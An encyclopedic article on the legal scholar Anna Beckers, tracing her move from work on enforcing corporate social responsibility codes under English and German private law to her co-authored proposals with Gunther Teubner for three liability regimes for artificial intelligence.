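# Anna Beckers: from corporate codes of conduct to liability for artificial intelligence

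## Legal training, doctorate and first academic posts, 2007 to 2016

Anna Beckers holds the chair in Private Law and Social Theory at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. She trained as a lawyer in Germany. Maastricht University's *Appointments of three new professors as of 1 September 2023* (2023) describes her research as combining comparative work on private law doctrine with a normative approach rooted in social theory. In her 2014 doctoral thesis, she argued that courts should hold companies to the social and environmental standards they publish voluntarily. *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which she wrote with the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, addresses who should pay when AI systems cause harm.

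Available sources only partly explain why Beckers, a specialist in contract and tort, moved from corporate codes of conduct to liability for artificial intelligence. Her profile at the Young Academy of Europe lists artificial intelligence among her keywords. It describes her subject as the interaction between the central institutions of private law and current changes in society, including the digital transformation, so AI fits her research programme. Teubner's *List of Publications* names her as his co-author on the AI book, and he had supervised her doctorate. Her academic profiles give no reason for the move, so any further explanation is inference. Plausibly, she saw AI as a second instance of the problem in her thesis, in which something new appears in society and private law has yet to settle how to deal with it.

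### Private law in brief

Private law is the law between private parties. It applies when a tenant sues a landlord for the return of a deposit, but not when a prosecutor charges a burglar. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, so a bakery can sue a mill that promised it flour and never delivered. A tort is a wrongful act outside contract for which the injured person can claim damages or another remedy. For example, a cyclist knocked down by the bakery's van can claim without having had any agreement with the driver.

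What the cyclist has to prove, and against whom, depends on the kind of liability. The ordinary kind requires fault, meaning that someone did harm on purpose or took less care than the law demands. A driver who was reading a text message was at fault; a driver who had a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel probably was not. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong by another who acts for them, so that the bakery pays for its driver's carelessness. (English law applies this to employers fairly strictly. The German Civil Code lets the employer escape by proving that it chose and supervised the driver with care, which is the sort of difference that keeps comparative lawyers in work.)

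Strict liability requires no proof of fault. In Germany the keeper of a car must in principle compensate people whom the car injures on the road, even if the driver drove well. Product liability falls on the producer of a defective product. If the van's brakes failed because of a manufacturing flaw, the cyclist can claim compensation from the manufacturer.

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. The van has no legal personhood, but the bakery does if it is a company, so it can own the van, sign the flour contract and be sued. Personhood can be limited to certain functions. For example, German law allows a child conceived but not yet born to inherit if the child is later born alive.

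If software drives the van, there is no driver who could have been careless. The software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which the bakery would be vicariously liable. A claim against the manufacturer requires a defect, which may be hard to show in a system that learned its behaviour from data and ran as its makers intended. German law can still hold the van's keeper liable, but it has no general rule of that kind for someone who uses a program that misreads an X-ray. Lawyers speak of a responsibility gap where an AI system causes harm and existing law makes no person liable. Tort lawyers took an interest in this gap because it lies in tort law.

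### From Frankfurt to Maastricht

Beckers studied law at Frankfurt and at Linköping in Sweden. German legal education has two stages, each ending in a state exam. According to her Maastricht University staff profile, *Anna Beckers (A.)*, she took the First State Exam, which completes the university degree, at Frankfurt in 2007 and passed the Second State Exam, the bar exam, in 2010. Between the exams, future lawyers do a practical traineeship in courts, public authorities and law firms. For hers, Beckers worked for a judge in commercial matters and for a public prosecutor in Frankfurt, at the Federal Foreign Office in Berlin, at the international commercial law firm Mannheimer Swartling, and at the European Institute of Public Administration, which trains public officials.

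Unlike most of that list, her doctorate pointed towards social theory. In June 2010 she became a junior researcher at Maastricht's Faculty of Law, and she wrote her thesis within the UM-HiiL Chair on the Internationalisation of Law, an externally funded visiting chair linking the university to the Hague Institute for the Internationalisation of Law (HiiL). In *My Remarks* (2014), Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University who followed the project on his blog, reprinted a programme that names the holders. Teubner, then professor of private law and legal sociology at Frankfurt, held the chair in 2009–2010, the private lawyer Jan Smits from 2010 to 2012, and the EU lawyer Bruno de Witte by October 2014.

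### How the question changed

The project began as an inquiry into what counts as law. According to an early description that Backer posted around the time of a 2012 conference, its subject was the "legal and constitutional quality" of rules on labour and the environment set by multinational companies, campaigning organisations and other non-state actors. These rules include corporate codes, which are published social, labour or environmental standards that companies adopt voluntarily. Beckers planned to use two bodies of theory to establish whether such codes are law.

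The first was legal pluralism, the view that states are not the only source of law. International football federations, for example, write rules, run tribunals and punish clubs in countries whose parliaments had no say in any of it.

The other was social systems theory, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of society as separate systems of communication, such as law, the economy and politics, each with its own logic. When a garment factory collapses, lawyers ask who broke which duty, buyers work out what it would cost to switch suppliers, and ministers think about voters. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In Luhmann's theory, law is a form of communication in which people sort conduct into legal and illegal, and people outside parliaments can do this too. A company that writes rules for its suppliers in several countries, inspects their factories and penalises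 breaches might therefore be making law in the full sense.

Beckers also asked the broader question of whether codes belong to a "transnational societal constitutionalism", the idea that sectors of world society, including business, can give themselves constitution-like basic rules without a state. She and Teubner helped to organise a conference under that name near Turin in May 2012.

By then her question was already changing. Her conference poster, which Backer included in the same post as the older project description, is about contract law. In it she disputed the common assumption that guidelines on corporate social responsibility are voluntary and so of no interest to lawyers. She wrote that they become genuine contractual obligations once a company introduces them through a code or a public commitment.

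Beckers was bothered by how badly existing law fit corporate codes of conduct. The rules on conflict of laws, which determine whose law governs a cross-border dispute, recognise only a choice between the legal systems of states, even when the parties have really chosen a company's own rulebook. Contract law bases its rights and remedies on the private interests of the two parties, whereas codes contain obligations towards society. A contract also normally gives rights and duties only to the people who made it, and a machinist in a supplier's factory, whose safety the code is supposed to protect, is usually not one of them.

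In the Dutch summary of her finished thesis, *Taking corporate codes seriously*, Beckers (2014) changes the question again, asking how substantive private law should respond to companies' increasing use of codes. A scholar can answer the earlier question, "Are codes law?", by classifying codes without telling any judge what to do, but answering the later one requires rules. Beckers also moved from a legal order beyond the state to the national law of England and Germany. She compared the two countries to see whether a uniform answer to a global practice is possible while law remains territorial.

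Some of the material changed along with the question. Conflict of laws, a large part of the poster, did not fit a question about substantive law. Tort liability, which she had mentioned on the poster only as something to look into, became a full part of the legal analysis, alongside contract and the law on unfair commercial practices. She also became more cautious about existing law. On the poster, she suggested that a company's public declaration might be enough to make a guideline binding towards consumers, but in the thesis she calls the legal position of a purely public declaration far from clear and argues mostly for reform.

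Beckers still used social theory in the thesis, but for a different purpose. The thesis follows a method called sociological jurisprudence, which uses social theory to identify what a legal rule must respond to. A lawyer using this method first asks what a company is doing when it publishes a code on its website and what readers come to expect from it, and only then whether the law should treat the code as a promise, as advertising or as nothing at all. Sociology cannot answer that last question alone, because what people expect from a code is a separate question from what a judge ought to enforce. Beckers therefore describes the method as combining analysis of the new phenomenon from outside the law with the internal perspective of private law theory. The term has a long history, but in Germany it is closely associated with her supervisor, Teubner. Calliess, Fischer-Lescano and colleagues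 (2009) used it as the title of a volume for his sixty-fifth birthday, *Soziologische Jurisprudenz*.

### Defence, prize and Florence

Beckers defended the thesis on 16 October 2014 and received the degree cum laude. Maastricht University's *Academic Ceremonies October 2014* (2014) lists Teubner as supervisor and N. Kornet as co-supervisor. Nicole Kornet was an associate professor of commercial law at Maastricht.

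The next day the chair held a workshop on the thesis's central suggestion at a theatre in the city. The programme listed all three holders of the chair, with Beckers giving the concluding remarks. Mark Kawakami, another doctoral researcher attached to the chair, had announced a more critical talk, "Not Taking Corporate Codes Too Seriously", on the pitfalls of too much law and on a "crowding out" effect. The term usually refers to the worry that people stop doing something willingly once they are required to do it.

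Backer praised the thesis as persuasive but said that he looked on the whole project "with dread". He objected to the word "voluntary". Calling a code voluntary, he argued, assumes that real obligations come only from the state, and on that assumption private rules always look unfinished until a state court takes them over. If law can exist apart from the state, codes might already be binding in their own way, with their own remedies. This is close to the question Beckers had started from in 2010. She had moved to a problem on which courts could act without refuting the idea that codes might be a law of their own, and a reader who shares Backer's starting point will feel that she gave up the more interesting question. But it is not obvious how an obligation that no court will enforce would help a worker who needs compensation.

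The thesis then won a second prize in the humanities in the German Thesis Award (Deutscher Studienpreis), which Germany's Körber Foundation gives to recent doctoral graduates. According to the foundation's *German Thesis Award* page, the jury looks for broader social relevance as well as academic excellence. There were 418 applicants in Beckers's year, according to Maastricht University's *German Thesis Award for Anna Beckers*. The foundation invited thirty of them to Berlin to present and defend their research before a committee, and gave nine prizes, a first and two seconds in each of three categories. The ceremony was on 26 November 2015. Hart Publishing in Oxford had just published the revised thesis as a book, *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes*.

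Maastricht appointed her assistant professor of private law and legal methodology in 2015. She immediately took leave for the academic year for a Max Weber Fellowship, a postdoctoral post with European Commission funding, at the European University Institute in Florence. The institute's *Max Weber Alumni Bio* lists her in the law department's 2015/2016 cohort. She remained an assistant professor at Maastricht until 2022.

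She continued to study corporate codes in Florence. In *Regulating corporate regulators through contract law*, a working paper from the fellowship, Beckers (2016) described the codes as a genuine form of regulation that companies themselves initiate. She argued that, if this is right, private law has to become more regulatory in turn.

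## The case for enforcing corporate codes through contract and tort

Beckers opens *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes*, her 2015 book based on her prize-winning thesis, with two disasters in the clothing industry. In 1911 a fire killed almost 150 garment workers at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York, where locked doors trapped people inside. In 2013 a building full of clothing factories collapsed in Savar, Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100. People looked to the state after the fire, and New York passed new labour laws. When the building in Savar collapsed, they also looked to the foreign retailers that bought from the factories, and several retailers, most of them European, signed an agreement with trade unions on fire and building safety.

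The law imposed few duties on those retailers. A retailer does not employ its suppliers' staff and has no contract with them, and company law treats even a subsidiary as a separate legal person, liable for its own wrongs. International law places duties mainly on states. Companies have published codes on these matters, but they usually take care to keep them informal. They post the code on a website instead of signing it with anyone, and some add a disclaimer that it creates no legal obligation. Many then write the same standards into their supply contracts, with a right to inspect the factory and penalties for breaches. These contracts oblige suppliers to follow the code, though the retailer itself appears to have no legal obligation to anyone to do so.

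### Why "voluntary" does not settle the matter

A code is voluntary in the sense that no legislature made the company write it, but the same is true of most contracts. Nobody has to rent a flat, but a tenant who signs a lease owes the rent. Beckers mentions a Dutch case from the 1970s in which a court relied on guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The guidelines were not binding, but the company, Batco, had accepted them in its annual report as guidelines for its own policy. Beckers cautiously suggests that this commitment was the deciding factor.

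To decide whether a code is a commitment of that kind, Beckers looks at how companies word their codes, why they publish them and what readers expect. She concludes that codes are deliberate promises to two audiences. Customers and business partners read the code while deciding whether to deal with the company, and they expect the company to keep its word. The wider public, including workers abroad, is not considering a contract, but the company wants its trust at a time when many people distrust large companies. Beckers thinks that trust needs special legal protection. She therefore wants courts to enforce the promise for customers and business partners, and to award the wider public compensation for harm. Hart Publishing's *Just Published* (2015), the announcement of the book, summarizes her view as being that national private law can and should make companies keep to their codes.

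The difficulty is whether the company intended to be legally bound. Courts in both countries normally ask whether a reasonable reader would think it did, and a printed disclaimer indicates fairly clearly that it did not. Beckers wants courts to weigh the company's intention together with other people's reliance. Her argument is persuasive where a company uses the language of promises to attract customers and says nothing about legal effect, but harder to accept where a disclaimer is prominent and the customer could have read it.

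### A T-shirt and an injured worker

Suppose a clothing company states in its code that its suppliers use no child labour. A supplier abroad employs a twelve-year-old girl, who loses two fingers in a cutting machine. A shopper who has read the code buys a T-shirt from the same factory for 15 euros, and later sees a news report about the accident. (The T-shirt has become something of a stock example: Verbruggen, in *Introduction* (2019), a paper on private law and private regulators, also begins with a consumer whose T-shirt falls short of a retailer's policy.)

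If the code is a term of the supply contract, the company can sue the supplier or end the contract. Neither remedy does much for the girl. A large customer can also require a code in its own contract with the company. The University of Wisconsin–Madison did so with Adidas, and went to court in 2012 when workers at an Indonesian supplier did not receive their severance pay. Beckers finds that codes also become binding through a company's standard terms or an umbrella agreement that governs later orders. The shopper has none of these, only a receipt and a web page.

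She must first connect the two. One option is to treat the code as part of her purchase, by interpreting the contract of sale or filling a gap in it. Another is to treat the code as a contract or a binding promise in its own right. English courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return for it. Equitable estoppel can protect people who relied on a promise without giving anything in return, but mostly as a defence. For example, a tenant can use it against a landlord who agreed to accept half the rent and then demands the rest, but she cannot ordinarily use it to start a claim. German law also normally requires a contract, with exceptions for a few kinds of one-sided promise. For example, a business that tells a consumer she has won a prize must give it to her.

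Even if the shopper gets this far, the remedies of sales law suit her badly. In both countries, a seller's public statements about its goods can help determine whether the goods conform to the contract, but lawyers disagree about whether factory conditions are a characteristic of a T-shirt that has no physical defect. A replacement from the same factory would come from the same working conditions, and a price reduction would save the shopper a few euros without helping the girl.

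The girl has no contract with the retailer. Both legal systems allow two parties to give a third person rights under their contract, so she might try to rely on the supply contract. Workers at Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers attempted this in the United States in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the suppliers had promised Wal-Mart to meet its standards, and that Wal-Mart had kept a right to inspect the suppliers but had not promised the workers that it would. Beckers uses the case to show that courts can give a company's public declaration no contractual effect. In supply contracts, the promise about child labour usually comes from the supplier, so a worker who could enforce it would have a claim against the factory but not against the retailer.

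Tort looks more promising for the girl, although in both countries a business is not ordinarily liable for failing to stop somebody else's wrong. Beckers considers liability for a careless false statement, but this requires a special relationship between the company and the injured person, and she has probably never heard of the code. A better argument is that the company took on a duty to protect workers by saying it would and then taking steps to do it, such as sending inspectors. A judge could then use the code to help decide how much care was enough, and could hold it against the company if it had promised yearly inspections and skipped three.

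The UK Supreme Court has since come close to what Beckers proposed. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), a case about pollution from a Zambian copper mine, it said that a parent company might owe a duty to outsiders if it claimed in published material to supervise its subsidiary, even if it did not actually do so. But the court was deciding only whether the affected villagers could sue in England, and a company can control a mine it owns more easily than a factory that sells to it.

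The girl's claim also depends on the kind of harm she suffered. The main German tort provision protects life, health, property and similar interests, so lost fingers qualify. It would probably not help her if the factory had merely underpaid her, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

The third route is the law on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers from misleading or aggressive selling. Consumers can use it in some circumstances, as can consumer associations, and the most useful remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. Beckers finds the law's scope unclear when a code is not part of an advertising campaign aimed at consumers. Lawyers must also choose whether to challenge a company's statement, such as a claim that its suppliers use no child labour, or its failure to live up to that statement. An EU directive supports the second approach where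 a trader advertises that a code binds it and then breaks a firm commitment that others can check.

The choice has practical consequences. In 2010 a Hamburg consumer association sued the supermarket chain Lidl over advertising about working conditions at its suppliers, and Lidl withdrew the advertising. A company can comply with that sort of outcome by deleting a paragraph from its website, which would leave the girl no better off and future shoppers less informed.

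### What Beckers would change

Beckers's main proposals adapt doctrines that English and German judges already use:

| Claim | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper: the code is part of the sale | Courts imply it as a term of the contract | Courts read it into the contract by interpretation |
| Shopper: the code is a promise in its own right | A broader equitable estoppel | Broader categories of enforceable promises to consumers |
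| Worker: compensation for harm | The code counts as an assumption of responsibility | The code creates a *Verkehrspflicht*, a duty to protect others from a danger |
| Worker: performance of the code | Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 | Section 328 of the Civil Code |

The shopper's remedy would change most. Beckers describes the company's obligation as a contractual duty to regulate, and thinks the best remedy is specific performance, a court order to do what one has promised. The shopper would ask a judge, on the public's behalf, to make the company police its suppliers, rather than ask for her 15 euros. Workers could ask for the same order, but only where state regulation gives them a right to it. In tort, the worker could claim compensation from the company, and the company's own code would help set the standard of care it had to meet. Under the law on unfair practices, Beckers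 would likewise use the code mainly to measure fair conduct, rather than treat its publication as the offence.

These changes would be easier to make in Germany. English courts imply a term when a contract would not work without it, or when it is too obvious to need saying, and a contract to sell a T-shirt works without a clause on child labour. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this strict approach in December 2015, weeks after the book appeared. Specific performance is a normal remedy in German contract law but an exceptional one in England. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open, partly because a court might have to keep supervising the business. Supervision would be even harder if a court ordered a company to police clothing factories on another continent.

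Also, few shoppers seem likely to sue over a T-shirt for the benefit of strangers. Beckers suggests that lawmakers consider collective enforcement, like the actions consumer associations bring against unfair practices. She presents this as a subject for further study, but without collective enforcement the contract half of her scheme might rarely be used.

Beckers does not call enforcement a panacea, and argues that it would need continuing public pressure on companies and mandatory disclosure laws. Both would help answer the objection that companies facing lawsuits over their codes will publish vaguer ones or none. Public pressure makes it harder for companies to say nothing, and disclosure laws can force them to report what they do. But the objection still has some force, because a company that reports on last year's inspections has not promised anything about next year's.

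The worker's claim also faces an obstacle in conflict of laws, a subject Beckers largely left out of the thesis. Under EU rules, a court hearing a tort claim normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. A German judge would therefore usually decide the girl's case under the law of the country where she was working, even if German tort law had improved. Pakistani claimants met this problem after a factory fire in Karachi killed more than 250 people in 2012. They sued the German retailer KiK, a major customer of the factory, and in 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed the claim because it was out of time under Pakistani law. In *Legalization under the premises of globalization* (2017), Beckers accepted that the rules on conflict of laws would have to change as well. She also proposed that international arbitrators could enforce codes, if reforms of arbitration law allowed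 national courts to supervise them.

### Regulation or ordinary doctrine?

In her 2016 working paper, Beckers argued that a company with a code already regulates its suppliers, and that contract law should spell out the rights and obligations the company takes on by doing so. On this view, the shopper's contract is partly a means of holding the company to its own rules. Lawyers usually call contract law regulatory in a different sense, when it imposes mandatory rules on the parties, such as a ban on unfair terms in consumer contracts.

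Jan Smits, who had held the Maastricht chair within which Beckers wrote her thesis, argued in *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes Under Private Law* (2017) that the existing doctrine of the applicable legal system is the best guide to whether a code is enforceable. The answer depends on the type of claim, society's changing view of whether codes bind, and the complexity of the doctrine. He concluded that society was not yet at the point where an average consumer could hold a retailer liable for breaches of a code. His article and Beckers's appeared in a collection that Beckers and Mark Kawakami, who had been the critic at the workshop on her thesis, introduced (2017) as a debate for and against enforcement in domestic private law.

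Smits and Beckers disagree less than this suggests. Both care about what people expect from codes, and both would presumably let the University of Wisconsin enforce its contract with Adidas. They disagree about the shopper's claim, and in Germany much of that disagreement is about facts. German judges interpret contracts according to good faith and common practice, so a judge who followed Smits's method but believed Beckers's account of public expectations could find for the shopper without any reform. Evidence about what ordinary customers think a code commits a retailer to would help a great deal to settle the point.

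The disagreement goes deeper in England, where estoppel does not ordinarily support a new claim, however strongly customers believed in the code. Beckers would change this rule because it fits the new practice badly, whereas on Smits's approach it is a reason why the shopper loses. His position gives companies and courts more certainty, but it offers little to someone whose problem is the doctrine itself. His conclusion about the average consumer also does not settle the girl's case, since a claim for physical injury is of a different type.

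### EU due diligence law

For a short time, EU legislation seemed to have made this debate unnecessary. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains, and to act on what they find. As adopted, it also made a company liable for damage caused by its intentional or negligent failure to prevent or end such harm. Member states had to apply their liability rules even where the law of another country would normally govern the claim. The girl would have had a statutory claim and largely avoided the conflict-of-laws problem. She would still have had to show that the company's own failure contributed to her injury, because the directive excluded liability for damage caused only by a business partner.

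An amending directive of April 2025 only postponed the deadlines. Another, of February 2026, removed the EU-wide basis for liability and the requirement to override foreign law. It also limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and an annual turnover above 1.5 billion euros, which must comply from July 2029. Member states no longer have to make companies liable for damage caused by their failure of due diligence, but where a company is liable under national law, they must ensure full compensation. The European Commission is to review whether a common regime is needed. Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021 expressly creates no civil liability for breaches of its duties and leaves ordinary tort law unchanged.

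The girl's claim therefore depends again on national private law, where Beckers began. The shopper's claim may even have become harder to make, because the directive requires the companies it covers to have a code of conduct as part of their due diligence policy, and a legally required code is harder to describe as a deliberate promise.

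## Working with Gunther Teubner on liability for AI, 2014 to 2023

Beckers had worked with Gunther Teubner since he chose her as a student assistant at his institute in Frankfurt. She recalled this in her inaugural lecture at Maastricht, *Private Law and the Institutional (Re)turn* (2024), and thanked him as a mentor. He held his Frankfurt professorship from 1998 to 2009, according to his Academia Europaea page, *Gunther Teubner*.

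Before AI, Beckers and Teubner both worked on corporate codes. In *Self-Constitutionalizing TNCs?*, Teubner (2011) argued that companies' own codes and the public codes written for them together form the beginnings of corporate constitutions. The programme for the October 2014 workshop on Beckers's thesis in Maastricht listed a talk by him, "Corporate Codes and Varieties of Capitalism". His session dealt partly with whether courts would enforce codes only in some countries. The book version of the thesis, *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes*, appeared in a series that Teubner edited with Hugh Collins and Christian Joerges.

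In the preface to the German edition of their AI book, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), Beckers and Teubner thank more than twenty colleagues but do not explain how the project began. The dates suggest that Beckers joined research Teubner had already started.

### Teubner's earlier writing on software agents

Teubner had written about software as a legal actor since at least *Rights of Non-humans?* (2006). In a 2007 version for the European University Institute's Max Weber Programme, which later gave Beckers her fellowship, he wrote that treating non-humans as persons is a way of coping with uncertainty. For example, someone haggling with a booking program wonders what price it will accept, without thinking about the electronics. Luhmann had held that only humans and social systems such as organisations could act. Teubner saw no compelling reason for that limit, since people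 already treated other things as actors.

He had also written about networks, such as franchise chains, in which firms cooperate closely without forming a single company. His book *Networks as Connected Contracts* (2011) discusses who should be liable when a network causes harm, and he and Beckers later drew on it.

Teubner set out three risks in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018): a software agent may make its own decisions, humans and software may work together so closely that their contributions merge, and computers may interact with one another in ways nobody controls. *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019), a post on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, called the article pioneering.

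The outline of the joint book was therefore in place before it appeared, but some of the conclusions changed. In an English summary of his article, *Digital Personhood?* (2018), Teubner argued for limited legal personhood for the single agent, the human-machine association and the "risk pool" of connected computers. In the joint work, only the single agent clearly receives it, and Beckers and Teubner explain in much more detail who would pay. No source identifies which of them did which part. They compare German law with English and American law, and Beckers had compared Germany and England in her thesis, so she plausibly contributed to that part.

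### Why one rule is too few

Hart published Beckers and Teubner's book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* around the start of 2022. (Maastricht's catalogue dates it to 27 January 2022, but Beckers and Teubner cite it as a 2021 book.) They developed the argument further in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), an article for the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*.

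Beckers and Teubner start from the responsibility gap. In German law, people who choose, maintain and supervise a machine carefully are generally not liable if it malfunctions anyway. The Federal Court of Justice has applied this rule to a faulty traffic light. Beckers and Teubner think the result becomes unacceptable once the machine makes decisions, and they cite the philosopher Christian List's warning that companies could delegate risky decisions to AI and then use its autonomy to avoid responsibility. Their statement that nobody is liable is too sweeping for road traffic, where the vehicle's keeper can be liable, but more convincing for a bad investment. They accept that product liability still applies to AI, but believe it leaves considerable gaps.

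Many lawyers would close the gap with one rule for all AI. Some treat the algorithm as a tool and would make its operator strictly liable. Others treat it as an agent and would apply vicarious liability, and a few would make it an "e-person", a legal person that pays damages from its own funds. Beckers and Teubner object that strict liability can put the whole cost on the operator when a programmer, a producer or an entire industry created the danger, and that vicarious liability works only if a court can identify the agent that did wrong. They argue that e-persons make sense only for software that acts in its own interest. If a thousand trading programs together caused a crash, the victim wouldn't know which one to sue, even if each were a legal person.

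The alternative is a separate rule for each kind of machine, such as lawnmowers, kitchen appliances and surgical robots. Lawmakers could adapt each rule to its technology, but they would need a great many rules. Beckers and Teubner expect that legislators would deal mainly with whatever was politically "hot", and that industries with more lobbying power would do better. They ask why strict liability should apply to cars while hospital patients remain unprotected from algorithmic errors. They would still allow special rules for an industry if there were good policy reasons.

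### Expectations between technology and law

Beckers and Teubner want a few rules based on types of risk. They take their types from "Machine Behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature* by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, who distinguished the behaviour of a single algorithm, of many algorithms together, and of humans and machines together. This typology gives the book a technical starting point, but it supports a division into three risks that Teubner had made on other grounds and published a year before the article.

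Beckers and Teubner also warn against deriving liability directly from the technology. A lawyer might use a language model to correct her spelling, then let it negotiate with a supplier and accept an offer, and later spend a week drafting a contract with it, until no one can say where a particular clause came from. She has used the same program as a tool, an agent and something like a colleague. Beckers and Teubner therefore focus on the socio-digital institution, the settled social expectations about how algorithms behave in a given kind of use. In their theory, these expectations link technology to law, much as the social practice of keeping agreements underlies the law of contract.

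Beckers and Teubner want to use sociology and philosophy as well as economics, because they think economists pay too little attention to compensating victims and to wider harm, such as ecological damage. This approach applies the sociological jurisprudence of Beckers's thesis to liability for AI.

It is hard to know when expectations have settled. For Beckers and Teubner, an expectation becomes institutional when people can assume that others share it. That seems measurable, but they also want social scientists to interpret what an institution means, rather than only report existing norms. A judge deciding a case about a new kind of AI product might then have two persuasive interpretations and no obvious way to choose between them. Better evidence about expectations would help, though less than it would in the dispute over what shoppers think a corporate code promises.

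### Three regimes

The proposals in the Yale article fit into a small table:

| | Actant | Hybrid | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A person delegates a task and cannot control the algorithm's decision | Humans and algorithms reach a decision that nobody can trace to one of them | Connected algorithms cause harm that nobody can control |
| Regime | Principal-agent liability | Network liability | Compensation fund |
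| Who pays | The user | Usually the producer first, then the other participants by share | The industry |
| Algorithm's legal status | Limited legal personhood | Member of a network | Part of a risk pool |

A court would turn to network liability only if the conditions for principal-agent liability were not met, and an injured person could use the fund only if neither regime applied.

### Actants and the $23 million claim

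Beckers and Teubner illustrate the actant with what they describe as the first known lawsuit over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm's decisions. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued an investment broker named Costa for $23 million over losses made by a supercomputer called K1. K1 was supposed to search online sources for signs of investors' mood and use them to predict US stock futures. It looked promising in early simulations but regularly lost large sums in real trading. On 14 February 2018, Li lost more than $20 million because of a stop-loss order, which sells an investment automatically once its price falls to a set level.

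Li's simplest argument would be that Costa broke his own duties as a broker. If Li could not prove that, the authors would look at what K1 did, and they set five conditions:

1. **A person or organisation delegated a task to the algorithm.** Costa did so if he had agreed to manage Li's portfolio and left the work to K1.
2. **The task required autonomous decisions.** K1 was supposed to make its own predictions, so this condition seems to be met.
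3. **The algorithm acted wrongfully, in a way no programmer could foresee or explain.** The authors treat K1 as a black box, a system whose decisions humans cannot understand, and call the stop-loss order unlawful.
4. **The action breached a duty of care in contract or tort.** The relevant duties are those Costa owed Li under their contract, which K1 was carrying out for him.
5. **The action caused the damage.** Li would have to connect his loss to the order.

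Conditions three and four are the weak point. Beckers and Teubner call the order unlawful without explaining what K1 should have done instead. Investors commonly use stop-loss orders to limit their losses, and a careful human trader can also lose a great deal of money in a day. Beckers and Teubner reject strict liability here because Costa would have to pay for any financial damage K1 caused, whether or not it did anything wrong. Their rule avoids this only if a court can tell a wrongful trade from an unlucky one. The German edition includes a section on the "reasonable algorithm", but the Yale article does not apply such a standard to K1.

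If Li met all five conditions, Costa alone would be liable as principal, the person for whom an agent acts. Li could recover his financial loss because damages would follow the ordinary rules of contract and tort, whereas strict liability often covers only bodily injury and property damage.

K1 would also need enough legal personhood for its conduct to count as a breach of Costa's contract. Current law does not give it any, but Beckers and Teubner think courts could grant it without waiting for legislation, as they have for some associations of people. In 2001, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised the legal capacity of certain civil-law partnerships. K1's capacity would be very narrow. It could perform or breach Costa's obligations, but would not need its own money, because Costa would pay. In other cases an algorithm could also make contracts that bind its principal.

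### Is this fair to the user?

Some lawyers object that this regime puts all the risk on the user. Beckers and Teubner cite Pablo Sanz Bayón, who has written about robo-advisers, as an example. These critics would also treat the manufacturer, or the company that supplies updates and other services in the background, as a responsible principal. The user often understands the system least and may have no way of changing it.

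Beckers and Teubner reply that the user chose to delegate. A manufacturer creates risks by programming, building and monitoring a system, and product liability covers those risks. The user creates a different risk by handing a task to a system that makes its own decisions. Beckers and Teubner think each participant should bear the risk it has taken on, so holding the manufacturer liable for the user's delegation would itself be unfair.

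This is a good answer for Costa, who offered K1's services to a client as part of his business and could have kept a human trader or charged enough to cover the risk. It is harder to accept for a small shop whose ordering software buys 4,000 umbrellas after a sunny weekend, especially if every affordable supplier uses similar software. The shop chose to delegate, but it had little influence over how the software would behave.

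It may also be difficult to separate the two risks. A model's unexpected decision can depend on training data that its producer selected, and then the user's risk in delegating is partly the producer's risk in designing. If the injured person can prove a defect, they can also bring a product liability claim. If not, the user pays for an error that, under Beckers and Teubner's third condition, even a programmer could not have foreseen or explained. Employers also pay for unforeseeable mistakes by their staff, but they can usually ask the employee what happened.

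### Hybrids and the journalists

For the hybrid, Beckers and Teubner invented a case based on the Panama Papers, the leaked documents that an international group of journalists used to investigate offshore finance. In their version, software marks, sorts and selects documents, and the journalists working closely with it publish an accusation of misconduct against someone who was not involved. The software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its results carefully, so nobody can identify an individual mistake.

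For example, the software might select a genuine document showing that a woman owned a shell company, but leave out a later one showing that she had sold it. The journalists would confirm that the first document was authentic and have no reason to suspect that the second existed. Their story would be false even though each part of the work looked reasonable.

Beckers and Teubner wrote two articles on whether such groups resemble organisations. In *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?* (2022), they argued that individual responsibility fails when human and machine actions are so closely connected that the group itself has to be the unit of action. They returned to the subject in English in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023). Both articles discuss whether responsibility should then be held centrally or spread across the group.

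The Yale article combines the two. The injured person must show that humans and machines cooperated, that they reached an unlawful decision, and that their activities were too closely connected to attribute the decision to either. She must also prove that the joint decision caused the harm, but not which contribution did. The law would attribute the wrong to the hybrid and make the people and companies behind it pay, who could include the producer, programmers, traders and the hybrid's human members.

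The injured person would normally sue the producer, which could then recover money from the others according to their economic benefit and control. Beckers and Teubner compare these shares to market-share liability, an American doctrine under which makers of the same harmful product can each be held liable in proportion to their sales when nobody can identify which one supplied the victim. In the journalism case, they would also allow a claim against the news organisation if it was the one in control.

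This helps the woman in the story, who could not realistically reconstruct how the newsroom and its software had worked together. The authors are less clear about why publishing the story was unlawful. In England and Germany, careful reporting on a matter of public interest can sometimes protect a publisher from liability even if an allegation proves false. A court would have to decide whether journalists keep that protection when they use software. If they lose it, the regime could discourage the kind of investigation that the authors praise and consider impossible without such tools.

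The hybrid's own legal status is also unsettled. Beckers and Teubner suggest that a future law could give rights and duties to the association itself, as Teubner proposed in 2018. For now, they prefer to treat the algorithm as a member of a network, which would require a smaller change.

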